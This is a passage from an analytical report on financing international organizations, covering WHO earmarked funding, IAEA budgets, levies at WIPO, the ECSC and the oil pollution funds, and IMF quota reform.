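The grant also pays overhead, which the WHO calls programme support costs and can spend on whatever it needs. The standard rate is 13% of what the grant spends on activities, so $10 million covers about $8.85 million of vaccine work and $1.15 million of overhead. The WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) puts expected overhead income for the base budget at $662 million over the two years, compared with $884 million from dues and $398 million from voluntary gifts to the budget as a whole. Much of the WHO's flexible money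 therefore depends on the earmarked grants it attracts.

When a grant ends, the WHO has to find another donor, pay the staff from flexible money or stop the work. In 2017, members noted "with great concern" how far the WHO relied on money from the polio eradication campaign, which would shrink as the campaign wound down. Grants can also end early. After the United States announced in January 2025 that it would withdraw from the WHO, it terminated several agreements at once, and the WHO lost $259 million it had not yet spent.

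### Graham's theory of funding rules

The political scientist Erin Graham argues that funding rules determine who governs an international organization. Compulsory dues fit the usual idea of multilateral government, because the members decide together how to spend them. Donors of voluntary money each decide whether to give, and if they earmark the money, they also decide what it is for. *Money and multilateralism* (Graham 2015) concludes that reliance on earmarks has produced an "increasingly bilateral United Nations". Every member still has one vote, but only over the money that members control together. *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham 2024) reports that in 2021 donors earmarked 61% of the UN system's $60 billion budget and nearly 80% of the contributions to its development work.

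Graham traces this change to the UN's early aid programmes, though many accounts date it to the 1990s. The Expanded Programme of Technical Assistance and the Special Fund relied on voluntary contributions and banned earmarks. Each government chose how much to give, and the members decided how to spend it. The Soviet Union partly got around the ban by giving money that could buy only Soviet goods and services. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), which replaced the two programmes, kept the ban until 1967.

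The pressure to lift the ban came from governments that supported the UN. The Netherlands, Sweden and others offered money for specific purposes on top of their unrestricted gifts. Earlier research emphasized wealthy donors that used voluntary funding to restrain international organizations. Graham (2017), in *The institutional design of funding rules at international organizations*, argues that governments hoping to expand the UN had their own reason to give donors more control, presumably that it could bring in money the UN would not otherwise get.

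The two motives mattered at different times. UN supporters changed the rule in the 1960s without intending to hand spending decisions to individual donors. About 40 years later, earmarked money had become dominant, and donors were using it to replace unrestricted gifts and limit what the UN did. Graham thinks members would never have approved such a transfer of power openly, but they accepted it as a series of small changes that each seemed harmless.

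This history fits the UNDP better than the WHO. The UN's first permanent financial regulations, from 1950, already allowed gifts for purposes the donor specified, so the UNDP's ban may have been the exception. The WHO could accept conditional gifts from the start, yet it relied mainly on dues for decades. Permission to earmark made the later change possible, but earmarked gifts became the WHO's main source of growth only because of a second decision, the freeze on dues.

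### Why donors earmark

Governments have to justify their spending at home, and an earmark lets them point to a particular result. According to the Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations*, defenders of earmarking also say it raises additional money and supports innovation. Iwunna and colleagues cite interviews with 20 current and former WHO staff, who described donors' preference for "concrete, measurable outcomes" that qualify as development aid. A vaccination campaign can produce such outcomes more easily than a new standard for medicines can.

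Earmarks also give large donors influence they lack under equal voting. Reinsberg observes in *Aiding the National Interest* that donors increasingly put national interests ahead of recipients' needs, so this influence may matter more to them now.

Poorer governments earmark too. Iwunna and colleagues found that lower-middle-income countries gave the WHO about twice as much voluntary money as upper-middle-income ones, and suggested that they might be trying to counter the influence of rich donors. A simpler explanation is that some may be paying the WHO for work inside their own borders. Pakistan probably was in 2024, when the WHO's accounts show that it gave $56.9 million, nearly all of it under a heading that mainly covers polio. Pakistan is one of the last two countries where wild poliovirus still circulates.

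### Which WHO programmes get the money

The tightly earmarked share of the WHO's voluntary income has barely changed in more than a decade. Iwunna and colleagues put it at 91% in 2010–2011 and 89% in 2020–2021. In 2024 it was again about 89%, counting everything outside the WHO's two more flexible categories, fully or highly flexible funds (nearly 10%) and thematic funds (just over 1%).

Large donors differ widely in how much freedom they give the WHO:

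| Donor, 2024 | Voluntary contributions | Of which fully or highly flexible |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $447.0 million | None |
| Gates Foundation | $320.9 million | None |
| Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | $257.8 million | None |
| United Kingdom | $239.6 million | $189.3 million |
| Germany | $161.1 million | $18.8 million |
| All donors | $2,855.6 million | $277.3 million |

Britain provided 68% of the flexible money. In 2017 its policy was still zero growth in dues, so it may object less to letting the WHO choose how to spend money than to a permanent obligation to pay. The WHO reduced its reported voluntary income for 2024 by $335 million because it doubted that it would receive everything donors had promised.

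The base budget for 2024–2025 looked almost fully funded in March 2025, at 96% including expected gifts. The total concealed large differences between programmes:

| Programme | Approved budget | Available or expected | Share funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health coverage | $1,966 million | $2,120 million | 108% |
| Health emergencies | $1,214 million | $752 million | 62% |
| Healthier populations | $438 million | $337 million | 77% |
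| Data, leadership and administration | $1,350 million | $1,167 million | 86% |

Another $383 million was not yet assigned to a programme. The differences were even larger in more detailed breakdowns. Not counting expected gifts, work to protect people from financial hardship caused by health costs had 44% of its budget worldwide and 17% in Africa. WHO headquarters had 120% of its budget, while the office for the Americas had 57%. The WHO forecast a $317 million shortfall in salaries for existing staff, mainly because most of the available money was highly earmarked.

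Earmarks explain only part of the imbalance, because the secretariat also chose where to put its flexible money. Of the flexible money it gave to technical work, 38% went to the programme for access to essential health services, which already had 111% of its budget. The WHO defends this choice by saying that the programme is a high priority and has the largest technical budget. Some regional offices were also short of money for this work, even though headquarters had far more than planned.

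The secretariat eventually closed the salary gap by using reserves, cutting costs, moving funds where it could and reorganizing its workforce. Final figures in the WHO's *Executive Overview* of its 2024–2025 results show that it received 96% of its base budget but spent only 85%, a difference of $535 million, while it was cutting staff. The WHO partly blames earmarks, but its own cost-cutting also reduced spending.

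### Nuclear security and the Iran inspections

The IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund shows why a secretariat welcomes voluntary money. The fund let the agency expand its security work after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 without waiting for members to agree on higher dues, and Findlay reports that contributions grew. Governments still asked for more help than the agency could give. Its advisory missions on protecting nuclear sites became so popular that it had to train many more experts to carry them out.

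Uncertain income made it harder to hire specialists for such work. According to Findlay, the agency could offer only one-year contracts for posts funded by voluntary contributions, and it lost many leading experts who would not leave a secure job at home for one that might not last. It also had no separate budget for raising and managing donations, so these tasks took up staff time that the agency needed elsewhere.

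Donated money can also run out before the work is finished, a risk the IAEA faced in Iran. In November 2013 Iran and six powers reached an interim agreement to limit its nuclear programme, which gave the IAEA more to verify. The agency's total costs in Iran were €12.5 million in 2014, up from €3.1 million in 2009. The regular budget did not cover the extra work, so Amano, then director general, asked members for €4.6 million in voluntary contributions. In August 2015 he told the Board that the work cost €800,000 a month and that the donated money would run out by the end of September.

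By then Iran and the six powers had concluded a longer agreement. Amano estimated that verifying it would cost €9.2 million a year, roughly 7% of the agency's safeguards budget. He asked for no change in dues for 2016, so donors had to pay for the first year. The cost was small for the governments that wanted the inspections. If members had added the full sum to the regular budget, the United States would have owed only about €2.4 million, but the increase would have required an exception to zero real growth.

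Findlay expected donors to pay, because the European Union and Japan strongly supported the agreement. He worried more that once public attention moved elsewhere, donors might stop paying and expect the secretariat to absorb the cost within a flat regular budget. Money also couldn't immediately replace experienced people. The agency let its Iran team choose the best inspectors and analysts from other departments and was slow to recruit replacements.

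### Do earmarked projects perform worse?

The best quantitative evidence comes from development aid. Heinzel, Cormier and Reinsberg (2023), in *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, studied 7,571 projects that the World Bank and five other organizations approved between 1990 and 2020. They found that earmarked funding reduced cost-effectiveness and performance. They attribute this to the extra reports donors require, which make projects more expensive to supervise and take up staff time.

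Donors might earmark money for projects that were already likely to do badly, for example in countries at war. Heinzel and colleagues tried to rule this out at the World Bank with an instrumental-variable analysis, which uses an outside influence on funding to isolate the funding's effect. The method relies on assumptions that researchers cannot fully test with the data.

Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, compared whole organizations and found lower performance ratings where earmarks made up more of the funding. This comparison is harder to interpret because donors may also earmark more when they distrust an organization's management.

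Neither study directly tests work such as inspecting nuclear plants or setting health standards. The WHO's results for 2024–2025, published in 2026, are closer to such a test, but they show no simple link between funding and success. Work to prepare countries for emergencies had half of its budget in March 2025, yet it met 86% of its targets. Work on access to essential health services was overfunded and met 47% of its targets. The comparison is rough, since the emergency programme had only seven targets and some targets are easier to meet than others. The WHO also reports direct harm from the funding cuts in 2025, when 66% of countries reported disruptions to disease surveillance.

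### Whether earmarking limits growth

Earmarking did not cap the WHO's total income. Iwunna and colleagues estimate that tightly earmarked contributions rose from $2.6 billion in 2010–2011 to $6.2 billion in 2020–2021, although the pandemic inflated the later figure. Fully flexible contributions rose only from $235 million to $285 million, about as fast as US consumer prices.

An organization with enough flexible money can offset most earmarks. Suppose its members plan to spend 60 on vaccines and 40 on disease surveillance. If donors give 50 for vaccines and the organization has another 50 in flexible money, it can put 10 into vaccines and 40 into surveillance, as planned. If donors instead give 80 for vaccines and the flexible money falls to 20, the total is still 100, but surveillance gets at most 20, half the planned amount.

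The WHO was partly in this second position in March 2025. Universal health coverage had about $153 million more than its approved budget, while health emergencies were $462 million short. Moving the entire surplus to emergencies would have closed a third of the gap. The rest would have had to come from unassigned funds, other programmes or new donations, so the shortfall was due to a lack of money as well as earmarks.

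The WHO was therefore limited in its freedom to move money and in its ability to do work that few donors wanted to fund. Its secretariat notes, for example, that partners are less interested in paying for data and innovation. Earmarking may also have helped keep dues frozen, because governments that could pay for their preferred programmes directly had less reason to approve an increase for everything else. The timing fits this explanation, but it does not prove that members would otherwise have raised dues.

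### Attempts to make donor money more flexible

Thematic gifts, which leave the choice of projects to the organization, are one compromise. At the WHO they grew from $14 million in 2010–2011 to $480 million in 2020–2021, but fell from $107 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024. The WHO's core voluntary account, which holds its most flexible gifts, grew from $237 million in 2023 to $277 million in 2024. Without Britain's contribution, it would have received only $88 million in 2024.

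UN members tried a broader agreement in 2018, the Funding Compact. Governments promised more flexible and predictable money, and UN agencies promised more transparency and efficiency. Graham reports that the unrestricted share of voluntary funding has since fallen.

The WHO also began an investment round, a campaign to collect pledges for several years of work. An event in May 2025 raised at least $170 million, about 4% of the base budget for 2026–2027. According to The Week's *WHO raises $170 million at high-level investment round* (2025), Switzerland pledged $40 million and Sweden $13.5 million, while nearly half of the total came from the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and two charities. Early pledges help the WHO plan, but donors can still attach conditions. Iwunna and colleagues had warned that opening such a process to private donors might further reduce member states' control over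 decisions.

Another option is to charge grants their full administrative cost, so that dues no longer subsidize them. According to the European External Action Service's *WHA79*, the European Union supported this at the 2026 Assembly, when the WHO still lacked 15% of its current budget. The EU also acknowledged that the balance between flexible and earmarked money "is also a responsibility of Member States". Higher charges would give the WHO more flexible money from each grant, but they might discourage some donors.

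Iwunna and colleagues cite a more radical suggestion by the researcher Max-Otto Baumann, who argues that avoiding a "toxic level" of earmarked money may matter more than securing a minimum of unrestricted money. An organization could do this by capping the earmarked share of its budget. In March 2025 the WHO had about $1.94 billion in flexible money for its base budget. If it had capped earmarked and thematic gifts at half of the total, it could have used at most $3.89 billion and would have had to give up roughly $670 million of what it already had. It would also have lost the overhead on those grants. Graham likewise expects that any shift back towards unrestricted money would probably leave the UN with less money overall.

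## Fees, levies and reserve funds

Dues and donations grow only when governments or other donors agree to give more. If an organization instead charges the companies or people whose activity creates its work, its income rises with that activity. International bodies have charged for patent applications, coal and steel production, oil cargoes and the inspection of chemical weapons. Patent fees have paid for decades of growth, but in each case the income also depended on who set the charge and what happened when the activity declined.

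### Patent fees at WIPO

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, runs a system that lets inventors file one international patent application instead of starting separately in each country. The applicant pays a filing fee, usually through a national patent office that passes the money on. The member states set the fee in a schedule that their Assembly can amend. Under WIPO's 1995 schedule, individuals from countries with average incomes below $3,000 paid a quarter of the normal fee.

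Article 57 of the Patent Cooperation Treaty (WIPO) requires fees to be set high enough that they normally cover the full cost of running the system. If a year ends in deficit, the Assembly can make the member states cover it, taking into account how many applications came from each. If members fail to adopt a budget, the previous year's budget applies.

Governments used the deficit clause when the system was new. WIPO's *Fees, Prices and Contributions* (1979) lists contributions of about 2 million Swiss francs a year for 1978–1980. A budget committee later recommended paying back 6.6 million francs, according to WIPO.

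Applications filed through the system then rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1985 to more than 100,000 in 2001 and about 275,000 a year in 2024–2025. WIPO's revenue grew 28% in eight years, from 387.7 million francs in 2016 (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017) to 496.7 million in 2024 (WIPO, *Annual Financial Report and Financial Statements*, 2025). Members' dues supplied less than 4% of the 2024 total.

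Members nevertheless rejected a fee increase when WIPO needed money. Scherer (2004), in *WIPO Proposal for PCT Fee Increase rejected*, reports that the secretariat expected 30,000 fewer applications than planned in 2004–2005 and a shortfall of 70 million francs, so it proposed to raise the fee by 12%, from 1,400 to 1,570 francs. The United States, Japan and South Korea objected, and patent lawyers' associations questioned why applicants should pay for WIPO's other work. The head of the US patent office told the lawyers that less than a third of each fee went towards running the patent system. Many developing countries supported the increase because their inventors filed few applications and the fees helped pay for technical assistance.

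Governments lowered WIPO's fees in 1997, which many observers attributed to industry pressure. By 2004, several delegations were complaining that WIPO behaved as if it served a private constituency.

WIPO now collects far more than it spends. For 2024–2025, WIPO (2026) reported income of 976.4 million francs and an operating surplus of 144.1 million. Investment gains helped raise the surplus to 224.5 million. Its net assets at the end of 2025 were 884.3 million francs, enough to cover more than two years of spending, while the IAEA's working capital fund would cover less than two weeks. WIPO could therefore absorb another drop in applications much more easily than it could in 2004. The size of the surplus suggests that the fees are higher than the treaty requires.

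Even with this income, WIPO cannot decide by itself how much to spend. Its members approved a budget of 857.3 million francs for the two years, and the secretariat spent 778.4 million. WIPO doesn't need to collect large dues because it has fees, but its members could still vote for a flat budget.

### The levy on coal and steel

In 1952, six western European countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common executive, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community. The founding treaty (CVCE translation, 1997) allowed the High Authority to charge companies a percentage of the average value of what they produced. It could set a rate of up to 1% by itself, but a higher rate needed a two-thirds majority in the Council, where the governments sat. Companies that paid late faced surcharges of up to 5% for each quarter of delay.

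The companies paid the Community directly. De Feo (2015), in *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*, counts 574 mining companies and 434 iron and steel companies at the start, with 20 banks to collect the money. The rate began at 0.3% and reached 0.9% within six months, which helped the Community build a reserve. The table below takes selected rates from CVCE's *Changes in the ECSC levy rate (1953-2002)*:

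| From | Rate |
|---|---|
| July 1953 | 0.90% |
| January 1956 | 0.45% |
| July 1962 | 0.20% |
| January 1972 | 0.29% |
| January 1980 | 0.31% |
| January 1997 | 0.17% |
| January 1998 | 0% |

The High Authority consulted politicians more than the treaty required. In 1955 it asked the Council before lowering the levy rate, and the Community's parliamentary assembly protested that the High Authority had given up its independence. From 1957 the High Authority consulted the assembly as well. In 1961 a parliamentary committee asked for a rate of 0.30%, and the High Authority set that rate.

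The levy's main weakness was that it was hard to raise during a downturn, as the steel crisis of the 1970s showed. The Community's 1978 budget was short by about 32 million units of account, its currency unit at the time. Members of the European Parliament discussed raising the rate from 0.29% to 0.38%, but De Feo reports unanimous opposition because the industry was already struggling. Governments made a special contribution of 32 million instead, and the general European budget supplied another 13 million.

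The European Commission, which had by then replaced the High Authority, could legally have more than tripled the rate without asking the governments. The shortfall arose because politicians did not want to charge companies more during a crisis, not because of the treaty limit. Yet the crisis also increased the need for retraining and investment.

British figures in Hansard (1982), the record of the UK Parliament, show the same problem. Steel producers paid an estimated £7.6 million in 1979 and £4.3 million in 1980, when a long strike reduced output. Meanwhile, the Community's grants and interest rebates for British steel rose from £9.5 million to £22.2 million. In a resolution, the European Parliament complained of an "ever-widening" gap between the Community's resources and the money the two industries needed.

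The Commission stopped charging the levy in 1998 because the reserves were large enough to last until the treaty expired in 2002. According to Maufort's *The resources of the ECSC*, governments then set aside the remaining net assets for a fund whose investment income pays for coal and steel research.

### The charge on oil cargoes

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay for damage from tanker spills, usually after the shipowner's insurer has paid the first part. The main one, the 1992 Fund, charges any entity that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year. Governments report who received how much, and the Fund invoices each recipient. A government is liable for these payments only if it has volunteered to be.

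The Fund's Assembly decides how much money the Fund needs and then divides that sum by the tonnes of oil received. In November 2025 it set a general levy of £8 million. According to IOPC Funds (2025), members had received 1,445,223,684 tonnes in 2024, so the levy was £0.0055355 per tonne. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes owed £55,355.

The Assembly sets separate levies for large spills, based on the oil each company received in the year before the spill. After settling all claims, the Fund returns what is left. It collected £118 million for the 1999 *Erika* spill off France and later refunded £51.2 million.

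This method makes income follow expected costs, regardless of changes in the oil trade. The levies payable by March 2025 came to £63 million. A year later they came to £34.5 million, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*, although the amount of oil received had barely changed. There was no general levy in four of the years from 1996 to 2025.

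The Fund has problems with reporting and coverage. It relies on governments to identify the companies that should pay, and in November 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on missing oil reports and unpaid contributions (IOPC Funds, 2025). The IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 123 member states, but the United States is only an observer and China's membership covers only Hong Kong. The Fund's director has also warned about spills from unsafe and uninsured tankers, because the Fund may have to pay costs that an insurer would otherwise cover.

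### Verification costs under the chemical weapons treaty

Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that has chemical weapons must destroy them at its own expense. It must also pay the OPCW for verifying their storage and destruction, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise. Article V has a similar rule for factories that made the weapons. The regular budget pays for routine inspections of the ordinary chemical industry.

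States with chemical weapons stockpiles owe the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) the cost of inspections, so no one has to negotiate a rate. But the OPCW had to pay its inspectors first and wait for reimbursement, and late payments contributed to a cash shortage around 2001. This income was always a small part of the budget, and most of it disappeared as states finished destroying their stockpiles. The United States destroyed the last of its declared weapons in July 2023.

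The four charges respond differently when the underlying activity declines:

| Organization | What it charges for | Who decides how much | What happens when activity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | Each patent application | The member states | Income falls, and reserves or governments cover a deficit |
| Coal and Steel Community | The value of coal and steel produced | The High Authority, up to 1% | Income falls unless the rate rises |
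| 1992 Fund | Each tonne of oil received | The member states, who set the total | The charge per tonne rises, and income stays the same |
| OPCW | Inspections of chemical weapons and the factories that made them | The treaty, at cost | Income and costs fall together |

### A levy on nuclear electricity

Several experts have proposed similar charges for the IAEA. Roger Howsley, who directed the World Institute for Nuclear Security, suggested that users should gradually start paying for many of the agency's services. The money could come from a levy on nuclear electricity, a charge on nuclear trade or a formula based on the size of each country's industry.

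Findlay gives a calculation by John Carlson for a levy of 0.015 cents per kilowatt-hour. The world's nuclear plants generated about 2.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2014, so the sum is:

2,400,000,000,000 kWh × $0.00015 = $360,000,000

The levy would have paid for most of the agency's regular budget at the time. A large reactor generating 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year would have owed $1.2 million. For a household paying 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the levy would have raised the price of electricity by 0.15%.

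But revenue from a fixed charge per kilowatt-hour would not have grown much. Nuclear output in 2024 was about 2.7 trillion kilowatt-hours, so the same rate would have raised about $400 million, roughly 11% more than ten years earlier. Over that period, US prices rose by about a third, and the IAEA's operational regular budget, despite zero real growth, rose by about 25%. The levy would have raised much more only if nuclear power had expanded quickly or members had raised the rate.

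Shea proposed charging a percentage of a price instead of a fixed sum, so that the levy would rise with inflation and governments would not have to renegotiate it. He estimated that 1% of nuclear generating costs would bring in $700 million a year from the United States alone. That seems too high, because American reactors generated nearly 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which implies a cost of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. This was close to the average retail price of electricity, and generating costs were much lower.

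Shea also proposed charges that would apply only to new facilities. Under one version, members would amend the Statute to put a surcharge on all plants built after a certain date. Under another, companies that export reactors would work with the agency on a safeguards plan, supply the equipment and include its cost in the sale price. Findlay describes a related version where the agency estimates the cost of safeguards at a new plant and the builder adds it to the buyer's bill. Existing plants would be exempt, which might make the change easier to accept, but the income would take decades to build up.

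### Endowments, emergency funds and unspent money

In 2006 Shea proposed an endowment, a permanent fund whose investment returns the agency could spend. He hoped for donations from wealthy individuals, foundations, the nuclear industry and governments, and pointed out that Harvard University's endowment was worth about $26 billion. Findlay suggested using such a fund for unusual needs with long-term benefits and leaving normal operations to the regular budget.

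An endowment would have to be very large to replace dues. If the agency could safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, it would need about €11 billion to cover the 2026 regular budget of €442.1 million. Covering just the €17 million that members cut from the draft 2026 budget would require €425 million. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, pledged $50 million in 2006 towards an international bank of reactor fuel. As an endowment, that sum would provide $2 million a year at the same rate.

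Other UN bodies have found it hard to attract private money. The UN Environment Programme had 32 staff working with banks and insurers, but private sources supplied only $5.5 million, or 2.5%, of its budget in 2012. The International Civil Aviation Organization did somewhat better by selling data and services, which brought in $5 million in 2014. The coal and steel research fund is a more successful model, but its assets came from decades of compulsory levies.

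An emergency fund could be much smaller. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, about 200 people staffed the IAEA's emergency centre around the clock for 54 days. The work used up the uncommitted money in the safety and security budget, and other programmes had to contribute. Findlay's grand bargain included an emergency fund for such cases. Its money could come from the agency's unspent funds as well as from what rich members would save when shielding ended.

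At the time, the IAEA returned unspent dues to its members as a discount on their next bills. Findlay puts these refunds at up to $1 million in some years. The agency also returned €2.8 million in unused voluntary contributions in 2014. Canada refused such refunds, and the Board had sometimes put surpluses towards equipment and buildings. Findlay therefore thought the Board could let the agency keep its surpluses permanently.

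If the IAEA had kept both kinds of refund, it would have had perhaps €3.5 million more a year. Within two years, that would have covered the €4.6 million it had to request for the first Iran inspections, but it would take about 35 years to accumulate the €124.2 million that members owed at the end of 2025. WIPO built its reserves from regular surpluses, whereas the IAEA now spends almost its whole regular budget each year.

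### Why dues remained

Findlay presented these ideas as supplements to dues, and most would have raised too little to replace them. Only a levy on the whole nuclear industry could have raised enough, but it faced the largest legal obstacles.

To make companies pay for safeguards, members would need to amend the Statute's finance article, which they have never managed to do, or renegotiate safeguards agreements with some 180 countries. Many countries would also need new national laws. Shea thought a surcharge would fit best into a new treaty, and said the founders might have chosen different rules if hundreds of nuclear plants had existed when they wrote the Statute. The Coal and Steel Community and the 1992 Fund had charges from the start.

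A levy would also change how much each country pays. Findlay calculates that if each country paid according to its share of world nuclear output, the United States, China, Canada, India, Russia and South Korea would pay more than under the 2014 scale, while Germany, Britain, Spain, Brazil, Mexico and the Netherlands would pay less. Most governments already thought they paid too much, so few of those facing an increase had a reason to agree.

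The secretariat did little to find other income either. It long resisted an agency-wide fundraising strategy and appointed its first officer for this work in 2015.

### Objections and replies

The most serious concern is that an inspectorate would come to depend on the industry it inspects. WIPO's experience supports this, because patent users influenced the fee through their governments despite having no vote. The danger would be greater at the IAEA if a company could threaten to withhold money during an inspection dispute. One answer is to make the charge compulsory and let governments set it, as the 1992 Fund does. Dues do not guarantee independence either, because the IAEA already depends on governments that own or promote nuclear industries. A levy spread across many companies might even be safer than relying on two governments, if no company could negotiate its own rate.

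Income from a levy on nuclear output can fall while the inspectors' work continues. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, but inspectors still had to check them. Germany has since closed its last reactors, and their spent fuel still needs safeguards. Members could solve this by fixing the total first and dividing it by output to set the rate. If output fell by 20%, the charge per kilowatt-hour would rise by 25% and the agency would receive the same amount. The remaining companies might object as strongly as the steel industry did in 1978, so the agency would also need reserves. Income would be more stable if the agency charged for each facility until inspectors no longer had to visit it.

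Some countries have a large nuclear industry but receive few inspections. If members paid only for their own inspections, Japan and South Korea would pay much more than China, which as a nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards only voluntarily. Findlay suggests a formula based on the number and size of a country's nuclear facilities, whether or not it is a nuclear-weapon state. Such a formula is easier to justify if the levy pays for a public good, since China also benefits when its neighbours do not acquire nuclear weapons.

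Such a formula would leave the agency nearly as dependent on its two largest payers. The United States and China generate roughly 45% of the world's nuclear electricity, about the same as their combined share of IAEA dues. If companies paid the agency directly, American payments would no longer have to wait for Congress to appropriate money each year, but either government could still forbid its companies to pay.

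Fees might also discourage countries from asking for safety advice. The Commission of Eminent Persons raised this problem for safety and security reviews, although it otherwise favoured considering user fees. According to Findlay, the countries that request such reviews usually pay for them already, so the cost has not deterred everyone. He suggests technical assistance should remain free for poor countries while richer ones pay in full. A general levy on reactors would avoid the problem, because a country would owe the same amount whether or not it asked for a review, and would have a reason to use services it had already paid for.

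Finally, parliaments may refuse to let an international body tax their citizens. Later European treaties did not repeat the Coal and Steel Community's power to levy companies directly, and the United States has not joined the 1992 Fund. A 2010 convention to create a similar fund for spills of other hazardous substances was not yet in force at the end of 2025, although the director expected the fund to start in 2027. But more than 120 states have accepted a direct charge on companies that receive oil. They agreed to it for a narrow purpose, kept control of the total and got compensation for their own coasts. The IAEA would find it harder to offer such a visible benefit, because most taxpayers will never see what successful safeguards prevent.

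## Weighted votes and replenishment rounds as a test of whether rules matter

The IAEA's regular budget and the WHO's dues may have stopped growing because of the rules for adopting them. Or the largest payers may not have wanted to pay more, and would have found a way to refuse under any rules. Many of the same governments also fund organizations with different rules, and how they fund those organizations is one test of whether the rules matter. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives more votes to members that provide more money. The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries carry out the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and governments have to negotiate the fund's total budget again every three years.

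### Quotas and votes at the IMF

The IMF lends to countries that are running short of foreign currency. Each member has a quota, which sets how much money it must make available to the IMF and determines most of its votes. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, each worth about $1.34 in late 2023. A member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus basic votes, which are divided equally among all members and make up 5.5% of the total. *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (Yaregal, 2026) puts Ethiopia's quota at SDR 300.7 million, which gives it 3,007 votes. Basic votes bring its total to 4,459, so Ethiopia holds 0.09% of the votes while providing 0.06% of the money.

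Druschke and Nievas (2026), in *The Global Democratic Deficit*, set out the formula behind the quotas:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the member's share of the world total. Openness measures its trade and other current payments, and variability measures how much its foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly reduces the shares of the largest economies. Members negotiate the actual quotas, using the result only as a guide.

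The IMF's charter requires a general review of quotas at least every five years, and any change needs 85% of all votes. The United States has about 16.5%, which gives it a legal veto, whereas at the IAEA it relies on consensus and the threat of not paying. Members must discuss an increase at each review, but they do not have to agree on one. Seven of the sixteen general reviews so far ended without any increase, most recently in 2020.

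Because IMF quotas carry votes, governments have a reason to want larger ones. China has long sought a larger share at the IMF, but it has only about 6% of the votes there, while it pays about 19% of the dues at the IAEA. The UN adjusts its scale of dues every three years to reflect economic growth. IMF shares change only if 85% of the votes support it, and one member's share can grow only if others' shrink. At the IAEA and the WHO the incentive is the opposite, since a larger share brings a larger bill and no extra votes.

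### The quota increase of 2023

In December 2023 IMF members approved a 50% increase in quotas, from SDR 476.4 billion to about SDR 715 billion ($960 billion). TBS News' *IMF governors approve 50% increase in lending resources with no shareholding changes* reports that governors with nearly 93% of the votes supported it. Every quota was to rise by the same proportion, which avoided a dispute over shares and, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder*, let the United States keep its veto.

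The vote did not bring in any money. According to the IMF (2025), members holding at least 85% of quotas must also consent in writing, as must lenders providing 90% of the credit in the New Arrangements to Borrow, a set of credit lines from about 40 participants. The United States holds about 17% of quotas, so the increase can't take effect without its consent. Many governments, including that of the United States, need their legislature's approval before they can consent.

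The increase was due to take effect by 15 November 2024, but the IMF's Executive Board has extended the deadline repeatedly, usually by six months. In November 2025 it moved the date to May 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025), and later to 15 November 2026. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the White House had asked Congress to approve the increase. In April 2026 the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was still waiting for Congress and said she was optimistic, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). The increase had not taken effect by late August, and it is unclear whether enough members consented by the November deadline.

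The previous increase took even longer. Members approved a doubling of quotas in December 2010, Congress agreed five years later, and the increase took effect in January 2016.

Weighted votes prevent other members from imposing an increase on the United States, but they do not make it pay promptly once it has agreed. In the 1980s the Kassebaum amendment demanded votes in proportion to contributions at the UN. The IMF has had such votes from the beginning, but its increases still have to wait for Congress because the officials who vote at the IMF do not control American spending.

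The delay has done much less damage than late dues have at the IAEA. The IMF planned to use the new quota money to replace what it now borrows from members, which would leave its lending capacity unchanged. Georgieva told Reuters that the IMF had a "big cushion" of resources. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also called the IMF's resources sufficient in October 2026, which does not suggest much urgency. The IMF can lend the same money again when borrowers repay it, and it covers its running costs mainly from interest and investments, whereas the IAEA spends its dues and needs new ones every year.

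### Replenishment at the Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do little harm to ozone but strongly warm the climate. Developed countries contribute to the protocol's Multilateral Fund by a version of the UN scale. The fund pays for factory conversions, technician training and other work that helps developing countries comply. China counts as a developing country under the protocol, so it has received money from the fund and not contributed to it.

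The governments first try to agree on the fund's total by consensus. If they fail, the protocol allows a two-thirds vote, but the majority must include most of the developed countries voting and most of the developing ones, so neither group can outvote the other. Governments have been reluctant to vote on anything. According to the Ozone Secretariat, when two countries wanted the same committee seat in July 2026, a speaker warned that a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the protocol's 40-year history.

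The fund's new money comes in replenishments, three-year pledges that follow a study of needs. Governments agreed on the terms of the latest study in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, published its estimate in May 2026 in *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026). Delegates examined it in July and asked the panel to answer further questions in a supplementary report. The governments then negotiated the total in Kigali in November.

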